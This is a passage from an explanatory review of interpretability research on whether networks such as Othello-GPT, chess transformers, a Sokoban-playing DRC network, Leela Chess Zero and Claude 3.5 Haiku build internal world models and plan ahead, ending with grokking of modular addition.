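Li and colleagues had used a more elaborate method. They adjusted the activations step by step until the nonlinear probe's output matched the edited board, and repeated this at several layers in a row. Later layers could undo a single edit because they could still draw on information from earlier moves, which the edit had not changed. When they changed the color of the disc on C4, for example, the next layer restored the original color, and the change held only after they repeated it at later layers.

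Each row of the table gives the average number of errors over 1,000 test cases. The no-edit column compares the network's ordinary predictions with the legal moves on the edited board.

| Study | Edit | Errors without the edit | Errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Change a disc's color, on boards that legal play can reach | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues | Change a disc's color, on boards that legal play cannot reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |
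| Nanda and colleagues | Switch a disc between "mine" and "yours" | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues | Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The network's list of predicted moves is always as long as the list of legal moves, so each illegal move on it displaces a legal one, which makes two errors. An average of 0.10 errors therefore means that the predictions were perfect in at least 95% of cases.

The strongest evidence comes from edited boards that legal play cannot reach. The board in the example is unreachable because black cannot play C5 without capturing D5. If all the edited boards had been reachable, the edit might merely have made the activations resemble those of some other game, and the network might then have produced the moves that usually follow in such games. But no game leads to an unreachable board, so the training data contained no usual continuation for it. The better explanation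 is that later layers use the encoded state of the squares to compute which moves are legal.

This does not show that they do so by one general procedure. Each edit changed a single disc, and a large set of rules, each covering a few squares, might also handle that. Lee and colleagues have since changed several discs at once and still found almost no errors, although they chose the best edit strength separately for each test case.

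The network's use of the board does not explain every prediction. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the network often computes the right moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. It may use a simpler method for crowded boards, where most empty squares are legal moves. But the encoded board still affects its predictions at that stage, since editing it in late positions reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11.

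### Could the probe be computing the board?

A probe learns from labeled examples, so it might be computing the board state itself, even though researchers credit the network with doing so. The activations must contain some record of the moves, and a powerful enough probe could use that record to replay the game. *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that this objection applies to the original nonlinear probes.

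Li and colleagues compared the trained network with an untrained one, whose activations also carry information about the moves. The same kind of probe got a quarter of the squares wrong on the untrained network. This is only a partial answer, because training might have made the moves easier to read without producing a representation of the board.

The linear probes are stronger evidence that the network represents the board. A weighted sum of the network's activations cannot replay a series of captures, so if it can identify the state of almost every square, the network must already have done most of the computation needed to work out the board position.

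The interventions most directly address the objection that the board exists only in the probe's output. The network makes its predictions without the probe, so if the objection were right, adding the probe's direction for "mine" to the activations should not reliably make the network predict the moves that would be legal on the edited board.

The objection is still a good reason not to rely on probes alone. Hazineh and colleagues trained a version of Othello-GPT with only one layer. It predicted legal moves about 95% of the time, and a linear probe could read much of the board from its activations. But when the researchers edited the board in those activations, the predictions did not change accordingly, so the network apparently did not use that information. Even in their eight-layer network, editing the board at a single layer worked mainly in the middle layers and had no effect in the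 last two, where the probes were most accurate. Hazineh and colleagues suggest that the network has already used the board by then.

Lee and colleagues ran another test of how much of the structure comes from the probe. They trained a probe that learns a separate vector for each square. For a typical square, about 60% of the most similar vectors belonged to squares that touch it on the board. They then trained the same kind of probe on artificial activations, made by assigning a random vector to every combination of square and state and adding these up for each board. That probe recovered much less of the board's layout, so the probe's design and the typical patterns of discs cannot account for all of the layout found in the network's activations. Lee and colleagues do not claim that the network uses these vectors.

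The combined evidence supports saying that Othello-GPT has a world model, an internal representation that mirrors the structure of a domain and that the system uses to produce its output. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) calls this model "accurate-but-imperfect". Some philosophers would require more before calling it a representation, but the suspicion that the legal moves came from surface statistics alone is no longer a good reason to doubt that the network tracks the board.

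### Other networks and other games

A result from one small network could be a fluke. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, on Othello games. When trained on the full set of random games, each model made illegal predictions less than 0.1% of the time. When trained on only 20,000 games, the models made illegal predictions between about 24% and 42% of the time.

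Yuan and Søgaard consider their evidence for a world model stronger than that of the earlier studies, but it is less direct. They showed that the activations of one model can be mapped onto those of another, but they did not read the board with probes or edit it. When the mapping method had no matched examples to learn from, similarity scores on random games ranged from 73% to 97%. They also gave examples in which the models represented neighboring squares in similar ways. However, two models could resemble each other because both had learned the same correlations between moves. The models in this comparison had also trained on only 20,000 games and still predicted many illegal moves. The study replicates the behavior convincingly, but its evidence that the models represent the board is only suggestive.

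Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, repeated the probes and edits on games with different rules, including one in which players remove trapped discs instead of flipping them. Linear probes for "mine" and "yours" worked in every variant. When a network had trained on both ordinary Othello and another game, the researchers could edit its representation of the other game's board nearly as well with the directions for ordinary Othello as with that game's own directions.

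They also trained a network on both ordinary Othello and a version with the names of the squares shuffled. The directions for the two versions at first looked unrelated, with an average similarity of 0.03, where 1 means identical. Rotating one set to fit the other raised the similarity to 0.98, whereas doing the same with random directions gave only 0.68. The network had therefore learned nearly the same arrangement for both versions, even though their move lists looked very different.

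All these boards came from random games, and results from a second Othello-GPT, which Li and colleagues had trained on about 140,000 human games, gave reason to doubt that the finding would extend to games between people. That model's top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time, and even nonlinear probes misclassified at least 9.4% of the board squares. Nanda and colleagues' linear methods also worked poorly on it.

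In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) suspected that the problem was too little data. Human chess games are much easier to find, so he trained transformers on the written moves of 16 million of them, one character at a time. The larger, 16-layer network made legal moves 99.8% of the time. All 100 of the games he sampled had departed from the training data by the tenth turn, so the network was not repeating memorized games.

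In chess, a probe has 13 possible answers for each square, six kinds of piece for each side plus empty. Using the "mine" and "yours" coding, Karvonen's linear probes got 99.6% of squares right, compared with about 75% on an untrained network. He then deleted a piece that the network was about to move from the encoded board. This edit raised the share of the network's moves that were legal on the new board from about 41% to 92%. Most of the illegal moves without the edit were moves of the missing piece. The edits were less precise than in Othello, and in one example, deleting a pawn also made the network's record of the other pawns less distinct.

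## Is the learned board model one coherent algorithm or many local rules?

Editing Othello-GPT's activations showed that the network uses an encoded board to choose moves, but not how it works out the board from the list of moves or the legal squares from the board. A programmer would probably write one short procedure for each job and apply it to every square. A network could also use a bag of heuristics, meaning many simple rules, each valid for some inputs, whose combined outputs give the answer.

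### The rule about A4, B4 and C4

In 2024 Jennifer Lin and three colleagues took parts of Othello-GPT apart to see which it does. One neuron they studied, which Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) also describe in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, follows a rule simple enough to write down:

If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, count B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs".

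The four squares form a line running inward from the edge. Every move must capture something, so if the opponent has just played A4 and the next two squares, B4 and C4, are occupied, the opponent may well have just captured the discs there. But the neuron responds only to whether those two squares are occupied, not to who owns them. If one of them still belongs to the player about to move, the opponent captured nothing along that line, and the neuron shifts the encoded board toward an incorrect state. Other parts of the network counteract this shift, and the encoded board is correct in later layers. The neuron also does nothing for the parallel line that starts at A5.

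The rules that lead from the board to the legal moves are tidier. Three lines lead away from a corner, and a move there can trap one to six enemy discs along each, so 18 patterns can make a corner move legal. The whole board has 1,036 such patterns. Lin and colleagues found 610 neurons that each fire almost exactly when one of a particular group of patterns is present. Neurons devoted to a single square, drawn from three layers, matched 75.2% of the patterns. With a looser standard for a match and no restriction on the neurons, the figure was 90.6%.

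Some other neurons respond to the move number, regardless of which moves were played. This helps the model predict legal moves, because a corner can't be legal in the first few turns. The team's best guess was that Othello-GPT uses a bag of heuristics, though they could not rule out that it also contains a single compact algorithm.

Singh and colleagues automated the search for such neurons by trying to predict each neuron's activation with a decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions about the board, at most four in a row. In the sixth of the eight layers, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced these neurons with the outputs of their trees, but its performance dropped sharply when they removed the neurons.

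They also deleted only the neurons that responded to one pattern. On squares outside the middle of the board, this cut the probability of the matching move to under 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.8% when a different pattern made the move legal. The neurons therefore seem to do what their trees describe, but the probability usually didn't fall that far without them, which suggests that other mechanisms contribute.

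The network's many local rules seem to share one linearly readable copy of the board. When the researchers removed the directions that a linear probe uses to read a square and trained a new probe on what was left, the new probe did no better than guessing.

Late in the game, the network often works out the legal moves at an earlier layer than the full board. Nanda and colleagues checked whether their standard for the board was too strict. They found the same trend when they required only 90% of the squares to be right, and when they required only the squares that make each move legal.

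### Would a real algorithm look any different?

A reader of Lin and colleagues' report replied that any algorithm looks like many local checks once it runs quickly and in parallel. A textbook circuit for adding two numbers in a fixed number of steps is made of gates that each perform a simple logical operation, and no single gate does addition. A program that checks for legal moves with a few loops also turns into a long series of small checks when it runs, and if a parallel machine does them all at once, they no longer have an order. On this view, a model made of local parts can still count as one algorithm if a short description could generate all of them, as a few lines of code can generate an adding circuit for numbers of any length.

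Othello-GPT also can't replay a long game move by move. To compute the board after move 40, it would first need the board after move 39. Each layer can use only what earlier layers have produced, so each move would take at least one layer. A game can last 60 moves, but the network has only eight layers. Nanda and colleagues likewise note that a step-by-step method would need about 60 layers. The network must therefore compute the board in fewer sequential steps, and combining rules that are usually right is one way to do that.

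This reply works well for the pattern neurons but less well for the A4 neuron. The 1,036 patterns are the capture rule written out square by square, so a neuron that reliably detects one of them is no more a heuristic than a gate in an adding circuit. But the gates in a correct adding circuit never need other gates to cancel their mistakes, whereas the A4 rule is sometimes false and other rules must then outweigh it. A network built from such rules could be right nearly all the time and still fail in unusual positions where the corrections are too weak. Tests that only count legal moves in ordinary games could easily miss these failures.

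### Testing for coherence

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* how lenient such counts can be. In a hypothetical version of Connect-4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, players drop discs until the board is full, and the only illegal move is to play in a full column. A program that picks columns at random, without keeping track of anything, would choose a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

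The researchers therefore designed two tests that look further ahead. They apply to any domain with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them.

- The compression test uses two sequences that lead to the same state, such as two orders of moves that produce the same board. A model passes if it accepts the same continuations after both.
- The distinction test uses two sequences that lead to different states. A classic result, the Myhill–Nerode theorem, guarantees that some continuation is legal from one state and not from the other, and the model has to tell them apart. In the giant Connect-4, a column with 998 discs has room for two more and a column with 999 does not, so playing there twice separates the two boards.

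A model accepts a continuation if it gives every step a probability above a chosen minimum. The random program accepts every continuation, so it scores zero on finding the continuations that separate two boards.

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets on their map. The models made legal turns nearly 100% of the time and often found the shortest route, and probes suggested that they encoded the taxi's location. Yet they did badly on the new tests. A street map reconstructed from the models' outputs contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. The models' route planning also broke down when the researchers forced the taxi to take detours.

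They also tested the two Othello networks that Li and colleagues had trained. The network trained on championship games did badly, but the main Othello-GPT, trained on random games, did well. Whatever mixture of rules produces its board model, it therefore passed a much harder test than the one that first led people to credit it with having one.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa et al., 2025) tested a different kind of coherence, on the premise that a model's assumptions about the world show in how it extrapolates from a small amount of new information. A transformer trained on planetary orbits predicted trajectories accurately, even for solar systems outside its training data. But its predictions of the forces on planets fitted a nonsensical law instead of Newton's law of gravity.

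The follow-up *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) compares this to the difference between Kepler, who described the shapes of orbits, and Newton, who explained them. The result is evidence against the model having learned Newtonian mechanics, but it is consistent with the model being able to predict orbits or representing them in some other way.

### Opening the taxi model

Apart from using probes, the taxi study examined only the models' outputs. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) looked inside the most accurate model, which had trained on random routes, and found a much better map than its outputs had suggested.

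For 99.6% of intersections, the researchers could tell with at least 90% accuracy whether the taxi was there from the activations at one layer. They also tested whether the model uses this information by changing the encoded position to an intersection next to the destination. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test, the model's next turn led to the destination in at least one trial. The evidence for streets is good but weaker. When the researchers inserted an intersection into the activations and gave the model a turn, the signal for the correct next intersection grew the most for 76.6% of streets and was among the five that grew most for 93.3%.

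The model made illegal turns when it confused one intersection with another. It stores thousands of intersections in a small part of its activation space, so their directions overlap. Normally the signal for the taxi's true location is much stronger than the rest. When a ride has gone on for a long time and the destination is still far away, which almost never happened in training, the true signal weakens and the noise grows. Another intersection's signal can then become the strongest, and the model makes a turn that would be legal there. Many of these mix-ups still produce legal turns, because intersections with similar activation directions tend to allow the same turns.

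Forced detours create these conditions, and the model made an illegal turn on 25.6% of detoured rides. Strengthening the true signal or removing the noise made legal turns much more likely again, which supports this explanation.

Beckmann and colleagues also reexamined the compression test. The model had correctly placed both taxis at the same intersection in all 146 pairs of routes they inspected, including 94 that failed the test. Moving the destination farther away while keeping the routes the same lowered the compression score from 0.983 to 0.167. A low score can therefore come from errors later in a difficult ride rather than from mistaking one place for two.

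These findings weaken the inference from bad routes to a bad map, because a good map combined with unreliable tracking of its location would lead the model to produce the same bad routes. The model still fails on detours, so the findings do not restore the earlier claim that it can navigate Manhattan reliably.

### An adversary at the chessboard

Chess provides a stricter test of whether networks follow the rules. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, tested networks for soundness, the property of never producing an invalid continuation of a valid sequence. If W(s) is the set of legal moves after a sequence s, and m(s) is the move the network chooses, then the network is sound if

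m(s) ∈ W(s)

for every legal sequence s that can continue. One counterexample is enough to show that a network is not sound.

To find counterexamples, the researchers had an adversary play white against the network. On each turn, the adversary considered every legal move and played the one that would make the network give the highest probability to any single illegal reply. Each game started from one of 1,000 ten-move openings taken from the network's training data.

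They trained 24 networks on random games, human games and games played by the chess program Stockfish. The networks trained on the largest collections made legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time in new games, but none of the 24 was sound. The table gives results for three networks trained on random games in the usual way, by predicting the next token.

| Random games in training | Legal moves in ordinary test games | Games in which the adversary forced an illegal move | Games in which it forced a false prediction that the game was over |
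|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 96.3% | 84.2% | 15.3% |
| 2 million | 99.1% | 69.5% | 30.3% |
| 10 million | 99.9% | 44.5% | 50.2% |

The adversary beat all three networks in nearly every game, but fewer of its wins came from illegal moves as training data increased. A false ending also breaks the rules, since none of these training games stopped early, but it is a different mistake from an illegal move.

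A network trained on 16 million human games looked much safer. The adversary succeeded in only about 39% of games that began with familiar openings, but in 67% after 20 random legal moves and 86% after 60. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that such a network looks sound because its moves tend to lead to the kinds of positions that good players reach, where it rarely makes mistakes.

### What the last layer can show

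Balogh and Jelasity also argue that the board a probe can read has little to do with how most of these networks choose moves. They had another adversary pick moves that made the probe misread the board as badly as possible. This adversary confused the probe but was much worse at forcing illegal moves. Of the illegal moves it did force from the network trained on 10 million random games, only about 14% would have been legal on the probe's version of the board, so a misread board could not explain most of them.

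They then compared the direction in the network's activations in which a small change would most affect the accuracy of the move prediction with the direction in which it would most affect the accuracy of the probe. The two directions were almost perpendicular in every network.

All these probes read only the last layer, which greatly limits the conclusion. By then, a network may already have used the board to choose its move. Hazineh and colleagues suggested the same explanation when editing the board in the last two layers of their Othello network had no effect. Perpendicular directions are also weak evidence by themselves, because two random directions in the 768-dimensional activation space are nearly always close to perpendicular.

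Balogh and Jelasity did not edit the board in earlier layers. Karvonen did so in a different chess network, and the edits changed which moves it made. The new results show that a readable board in the last layer does not guarantee legal moves, but they leave open whether chess networks use a board to choose moves.

Having the correct board available in the last layer did not make the networks follow the rules. Some networks were trained to report the board as well as predict moves. With 10 million random games, this training made the last-layer probe almost perfectly accurate, but the strongest adversary still won about 98% of games.

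### Tracking the board and knowing the rules

An illegal move can come from losing track of the pieces or from misapplying the rules. Balogh and Jelasity point out that only some errors, such as trying to move a piece that isn't there, clearly show which. Their strongest adversary more often produced errors such as moving a piece that must stay put to protect the king, which could have either cause. Two other studies test these two abilities separately.

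In *Chess-World-Model*, Walker and Lyons (2026) tested tracking alone by training several kinds of network to report the complete state of a chess game after every move. An answer counted as correct only if every detail was right. On human games, their largest networks got at least 99.95% of states right. On random games of the same lengths, they got between 96.6% and 99.0%. On random games played to their natural end, which are often much longer, the best network got only about 80%. These networks had learned to update the board well beyond familiar positions, but they made more errors in long games.

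Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested the rules alone. Their network received the current board as input, so it had nothing to track. It learned to copy Stockfish's moves and made only legal moves on ordinary test positions. The researchers then gave it positions of kinds they had removed from its training data or that ordinary chess cannot produce:

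| Type of position | Legal moves |
|---|---|
| Puzzles with extra pieces or two bishops on the same color | 99.6% |
| Game positions with extra pieces, such as three white queens | 97.2% |
| Shuffled starting positions from the variant Chess960 | 96.5% |
| Boards with up to 15 white knights and four rooks | 90.2% |

In the puzzles, the network's only illegal moves were with pinned pieces, which must stay where they are to shield the king. It made this mistake in 4 of the 342 positions with a pinned piece. A network that had only memorized which moves go with familiar positions should have done far worse. The researchers designed these tests to expose failures and found some, so the network does not always follow the rules. But unlike Balogh and Jelasity's adversary, they did not search for the positions where this particular network was most likely to make an illegal move. Such a search might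 find many more failures.

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla and colleagues trained one network on both ordinary Othello and a variant in which a capture flips only the two outermost discs of a trapped line. The same opening moves can be legal in both games but lead to different boards. The network encoded the boards of both games in much the same way, but a small circuit in the fourth and fifth layers indicated which game it was playing.

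The researchers pushed this circuit toward one game or the other before any move had settled which game was being played. Among moves legal in only one of the games, ordinary Othello's share of the network's probability rose from 48% to 68% when they pushed toward ordinary Othello and fell to 1% when they pushed toward the other game. The network had therefore not learned two unrelated sets of rules, though it may still use many local rules to update the board model it shares between the games.

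The evidence supports the claim that Othello-GPT tracks the board. The encoded board is accurate, affects the network's moves and passes the coherence tests, even though the network computes it with some rules that are often wrong on their own. The evidence supports only a narrower version of the claim that the network has learned the rules of the game. Its neurons cover most of the ways a move can be legal, and it uses them reliably in the kind of games it was trained on. But nobody has found a capture rule in it that works the same way on every line, and the A4 neuron shows that at least part of what it learned is specific to particular squares.

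The chess networks also track the board well in games like those they trained on, but the adversary results show that they don't follow the rules in every position. Whether they count as knowing the rules depends on how many mistakes we allow. People who know the rules of chess sometimes overlook a pin, and the taxi model made illegal turns despite having a good map. Researchers would have to trace the chess networks' errors through the earlier layers, as Beckmann and colleagues did for the taxi model, to find out whether the illegal moves are similar slips or gaps in what the networks learned.

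## Do networks that appear to plan compute future moves?

Othello-GPT represents the current board, but nobody has shown that it plans. A planner works out what it will do several moves ahead and uses this to choose its next move. Some networks play games as if they plan, although nobody programmed them to. They may instead have learned good reactions to the current position. A chess player who has seen many knight forks (a knight attacking two pieces at once) can play one by recognizing the arrangement of the pieces, without thinking about any later move.

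Planning can mean look-ahead or search. Look-ahead means representing future moves and using them to choose the present one. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) defines search as producing several possible plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best. A system can look ahead without searching if it represents only one line of play.

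### Thinking time in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to finish.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network called DRC to play Sokoban by rewarding it for putting boxes on targets. They gave it no model of the game and no search procedure. DRC's three layers run three times before each move, and their activations carry over to the next move.

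The researchers took a "behaviourist approach" and judged planning by its effects. They expected a planner to handle new situations, learn from little data and improve when given more time. DRC solved 99% of new levels at the easiest of three difficulty settings. It had trained on levels with four boxes, but its performance fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven. Making the player stand still for up to ten steps at the start of medium-difficulty levels raised DRC's success rate by about 5%.

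The last result is the most suggestive of planning, because standing still gives the network no new information about the level. It shows that DRC keeps doing useful computation over several steps, but not that it computes future moves. Learned reactions that take several steps to settle might also benefit from the extra time.

### Reading and editing the plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network of the same design. DRC's activations are laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for each square in each layer. The researchers trained linear probes to predict two things from a square's 32 numbers: the direction from which the player would next step onto the square, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Each probe could also predict that the event would never happen.

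The probes did far better than probes given the board itself, so the network had already computed much of what was needed to predict its own moves. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, though sometimes an arrow was missing.

As the network ran, the routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at a time. In one level, the network first formed an obvious route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers held the player still for five steps, the predicted routes came to match the player's later moves more closely. This may explain why extra time helps DRC solve more levels.

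A network that only reacts to the board in regular ways would also make predictable moves, so Bush and colleagues edited the plan to test whether DRC uses it. They built levels with a short and a long route to the same goal, where the network normally took the short one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to activations on the short route, and its vector for a direction to activations at the start of the long route. They counted an edit as successful only if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the edits with vectors from untrained probes.

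| Layer edited | Player took the long route | Same, with untrained probes | Box took the long route | Same, with untrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The board had not changed, so a reaction to the visible position cannot explain the new behavior. The edits specified only the start of the long route, and the network worked out the rest. But the levels were simple and handmade, and the researchers blocked the short route at every step, which left the network few alternatives.

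Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) used a harder test, with thousands of positions from difficult levels. Editing the planned direction of a box changed its movement as intended 49.3% of the time. This rose to 82.5% when they tried all three other directions and counted a success if any worked without getting the box stuck. Editing the player's own planned direction worked only 7.1% of the time, so the plan seems to consist mainly of box movements. A probe could predict over 90% of these movements 50 steps in advance. If the researchers stopped editing partway through a bad plan, the network usually formed a better one and followed it.

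DRC's player sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, which looks like a flaw because every step reduces its reward. The study also found that most of these circles start in the first five steps of a level, and that the plan improves faster during them than at comparable times. Forcing the player to wait six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. Most of the circling therefore seems to give the network time to improve its plan before it makes a push it can't undo.

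### Does DRC compare plans?

The 2024 study found strong evidence of a plan but no evidence of search. The researchers could not find where the network stored how good each plan was. The extra time the network needed on a level also didn't correlate with how much work a standard search program had to do on it. The researchers had low confidence that search was absent, since the network might search in a way they had not thought to look for.

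Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, came closer to an answer by examining the network's weights. They found that DRC stores its plan in individual channels, each holding one number per square. In a channel for "right", for example, a high number on a square means a box there will move right. Erasing what 37 of these channels had stored from earlier steps cut the network's success rate by 41.3%, compared with 10.5% for 37 channels that seemed unrelated to the plan.

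The weights between these channels build the plan in four steps:

1. The network marks the first few squares of possible routes next to boxes and targets.
2. Other weights extend each route by a square at a time, and turn it when it can't go straight on.
3. Obstacles contribute negative numbers, which the same weights carry back along a route, erasing the part that led to the obstacle.
4. Where two routes leave the same box in different directions, their channels suppress each other until only the stronger remains.

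The researchers tested the last step on a level with two equally good routes. Both routes were active at first, but one soon suppressed the other. When they deleted the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active. They also used their account to improve DRC, which had trained only on 10-by-10 grids. Making the weights that extend routes 1.4 times as strong enabled it to solve a 40-by-40 level.

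DRC does more than look ahead along one line, because it holds alternative routes at the same time and selects one. It is less clear whether it evaluates them. Taufeeque and colleagues liken the activations to value estimates, since targets raise them and obstacles lower them. But the activations don't record a route's length, even though every extra step reduces the reward. The network tends to select short routes because they connect a box to a target sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes. Selection depends more on which route connects first than on a comparison of outcomes, so DRC only partly meets the 2024 definition of search.

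### A chess move two turns ahead

Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, normally combines a neural network with a separate search procedure that tries out lines of play. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search procedure, so that it picks a move in a single forward pass. The network is a transformer that treats each square of the board as a token, so researchers can examine its activations square by square.

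Researchers chose 22,500 chess puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not, each with only one winning line. In one puzzle, white moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and white checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The rook move is the third, counting each player's turn as one move. The researchers wanted to know whether Leela represents this third move before choosing the first.

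A simple probe identified the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with random weights. The 92% applies only to puzzles that Leela solves, so it does not measure how often the network looks ahead in ordinary play.

To test whether Leela uses this information, the researchers made a small change to each position, such as removing a piece. They picked changes that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's, to avoid disturbing simple reactions that both networks share. They then ran Leela on the original position but replaced the activations on one square with those from the changed position.

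Replacing the activations on the third move's destination square had an unusually large effect. At layer 10, the average effect was equivalent to lowering the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%, compared with a fall from 50% to about 37% for the most influential unrelated square. The researchers also found an attention head that carries information from the third move's destination to the first move's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, zeroing one number in this head, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%.

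Another experiment suggests that Leela computes what a piece could do after arriving on a square that it has not yet reached. Some of Leela's attention heads follow the moves of one kind of piece, such as a rook. When the researchers stopped these heads from carrying information out of the third move's destination, the odds of the correct first move fell greatly in 60% of the longer puzzles. Blocking the heads for other kinds of piece had little effect. These results make it less plausible that h4 matters only because of its role in the current position, where perhaps Leela has learned that a knight sacrifice works when a rook can reach an open square near the king.

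Jenner and colleagues tested only one line of play per puzzle and did not claim to have found search. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, looked for search in 609 puzzles with two good lines, where Leela gave each first move a probability of about one half. Disturbing the third move's destination in one line often made Leela more likely to begin the other. This suggests that the network represents both lines, but it is weak evidence that it compares them, because the two first moves share nearly all the probability and weakening one automatically favors the other. Cruz also found faint traces of the seventh move, but could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching.

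### Solutions that Leela finds and does not play

Even when look-ahead finds the right move, Leela may play another. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025, revised 2026), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek worked out, for each layer, which move the network would choose if its computation stopped there. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the winning move ranked first at a middle layer but not in the final output.

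Jenner and colleagues' tests gave similar results on these puzzles, though the effects were somewhat smaller. A probe still predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on puzzles that Leela solved. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the puzzles, but Leela usually played a quiet move instead. The researchers suspected that late layers favor safe play, which is sensible in most games. When they edited the activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats, Leela solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

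That figure may overstate how many solutions the preference for safety was blocking. On a more general set of puzzles, the same edit also let Leela solve about a third of those that no layer had solved before. The edit may make Leela more aggressive in general, which helps in puzzles full of sacrifices. In the puzzles behind that figure, though, the middle layers had found the winning moves without any edit, so Leela's wrong answers are poor evidence that it can't find these combinations. Finding look-ahead inside a network also does not guarantee that the look-ahead will determine its moves.

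### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Planning can help a language model predict the next word, even though it writes one token at a time. In *tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a researcher who worked on Anthropic's Claude gives a small example. To answer "An astronomer" when asked who studies the stars, a model has to settle on "astronomer" before it can choose "An" over "A". Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that models cannot plan because they write one token at a time. This inference mistakes the task a model was trained on for a full description of what the model does.

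Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied a longer case of apparent planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. They gave it the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The model could have done this without planning, by writing a sensible line and choosing a rhyme only at the last word.

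The researchers approximated the model's computation with features that people can interpret. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers then suppressed both features in the original model and added one for "green", which they had found in another poem. This changed the model's prediction for the last word when they made the edit at the line break, but had no effect at any other token.

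The experiment largely rules out the possibility that the model improvised the last word of this couplet, but it does not show how often the model plans its rhymes. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, and they cannot say whether the model had no plan in the others or their method missed it. The method worked on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those.

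Lindsey and colleagues describe the model as considering several possible endings. The features for "rabbit" and "habit" show two candidates at once, but these experiments don't show that the model works out the line each would require and chooses the better one. The candidates could come from a learned reaction to "grab it", which sounds like both words, and to the carrot, which suggests a rabbit. Even so, this reaction produces a word the model hasn't written yet, and that word influences how the line ends.

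## Can two networks with identical behavior run different algorithms?

A network that plans and one that only reacts would probably behave differently on some untested puzzle or poem. Addition on a clock face, however, has so few possible questions that researchers can test every one. Networks can answer them all correctly and perhaps still compute the answers in different ways.

### A transformer that learns late

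Six hours after 8 o'clock, it is 2 o'clock. This is addition modulo 12, in which the count starts again after every 12 steps. Any other whole number can replace 12. Modulo 113, for example, 100 + 20 = 7.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. The input is two numbers from 0 to 112 and an equals sign, and the output is a score for each of the 113 possible answers. The network receives the numbers as arbitrary labels, so nothing in the input indicates that 8 comes after 7. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible sums and held out the rest for testing.

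The network soon got all the training sums right but did badly on the held-out ones, as if it had memorized the answers. Thousands more passes through the training data seemed to change nothing. Then, after around 10,000 passes, accuracy on the held-out sums rose to nearly 100%.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) had reported such late jumps and called them grokking. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) write in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that a researcher discovered the effect after forgetting to stop a training run before going on vacation.

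### The Clock

Nanda and colleagues worked out the trained network's method from its weights and activations. Other researchers later named it the Clock. On an ordinary clock face, it would add 8 and 6 as follows:

1. Turn each number into an angle. Each hour is 30°, so 8 becomes 240° and 6 becomes 180°. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. Here the points are (−0.5, −0.87) and (−1, 0).
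2. Add the angles. The network has only the coordinates, but two trigonometric identities are enough: cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y. They give (0.5, 0.87), which is the point at 60°, or 2 o'clock.
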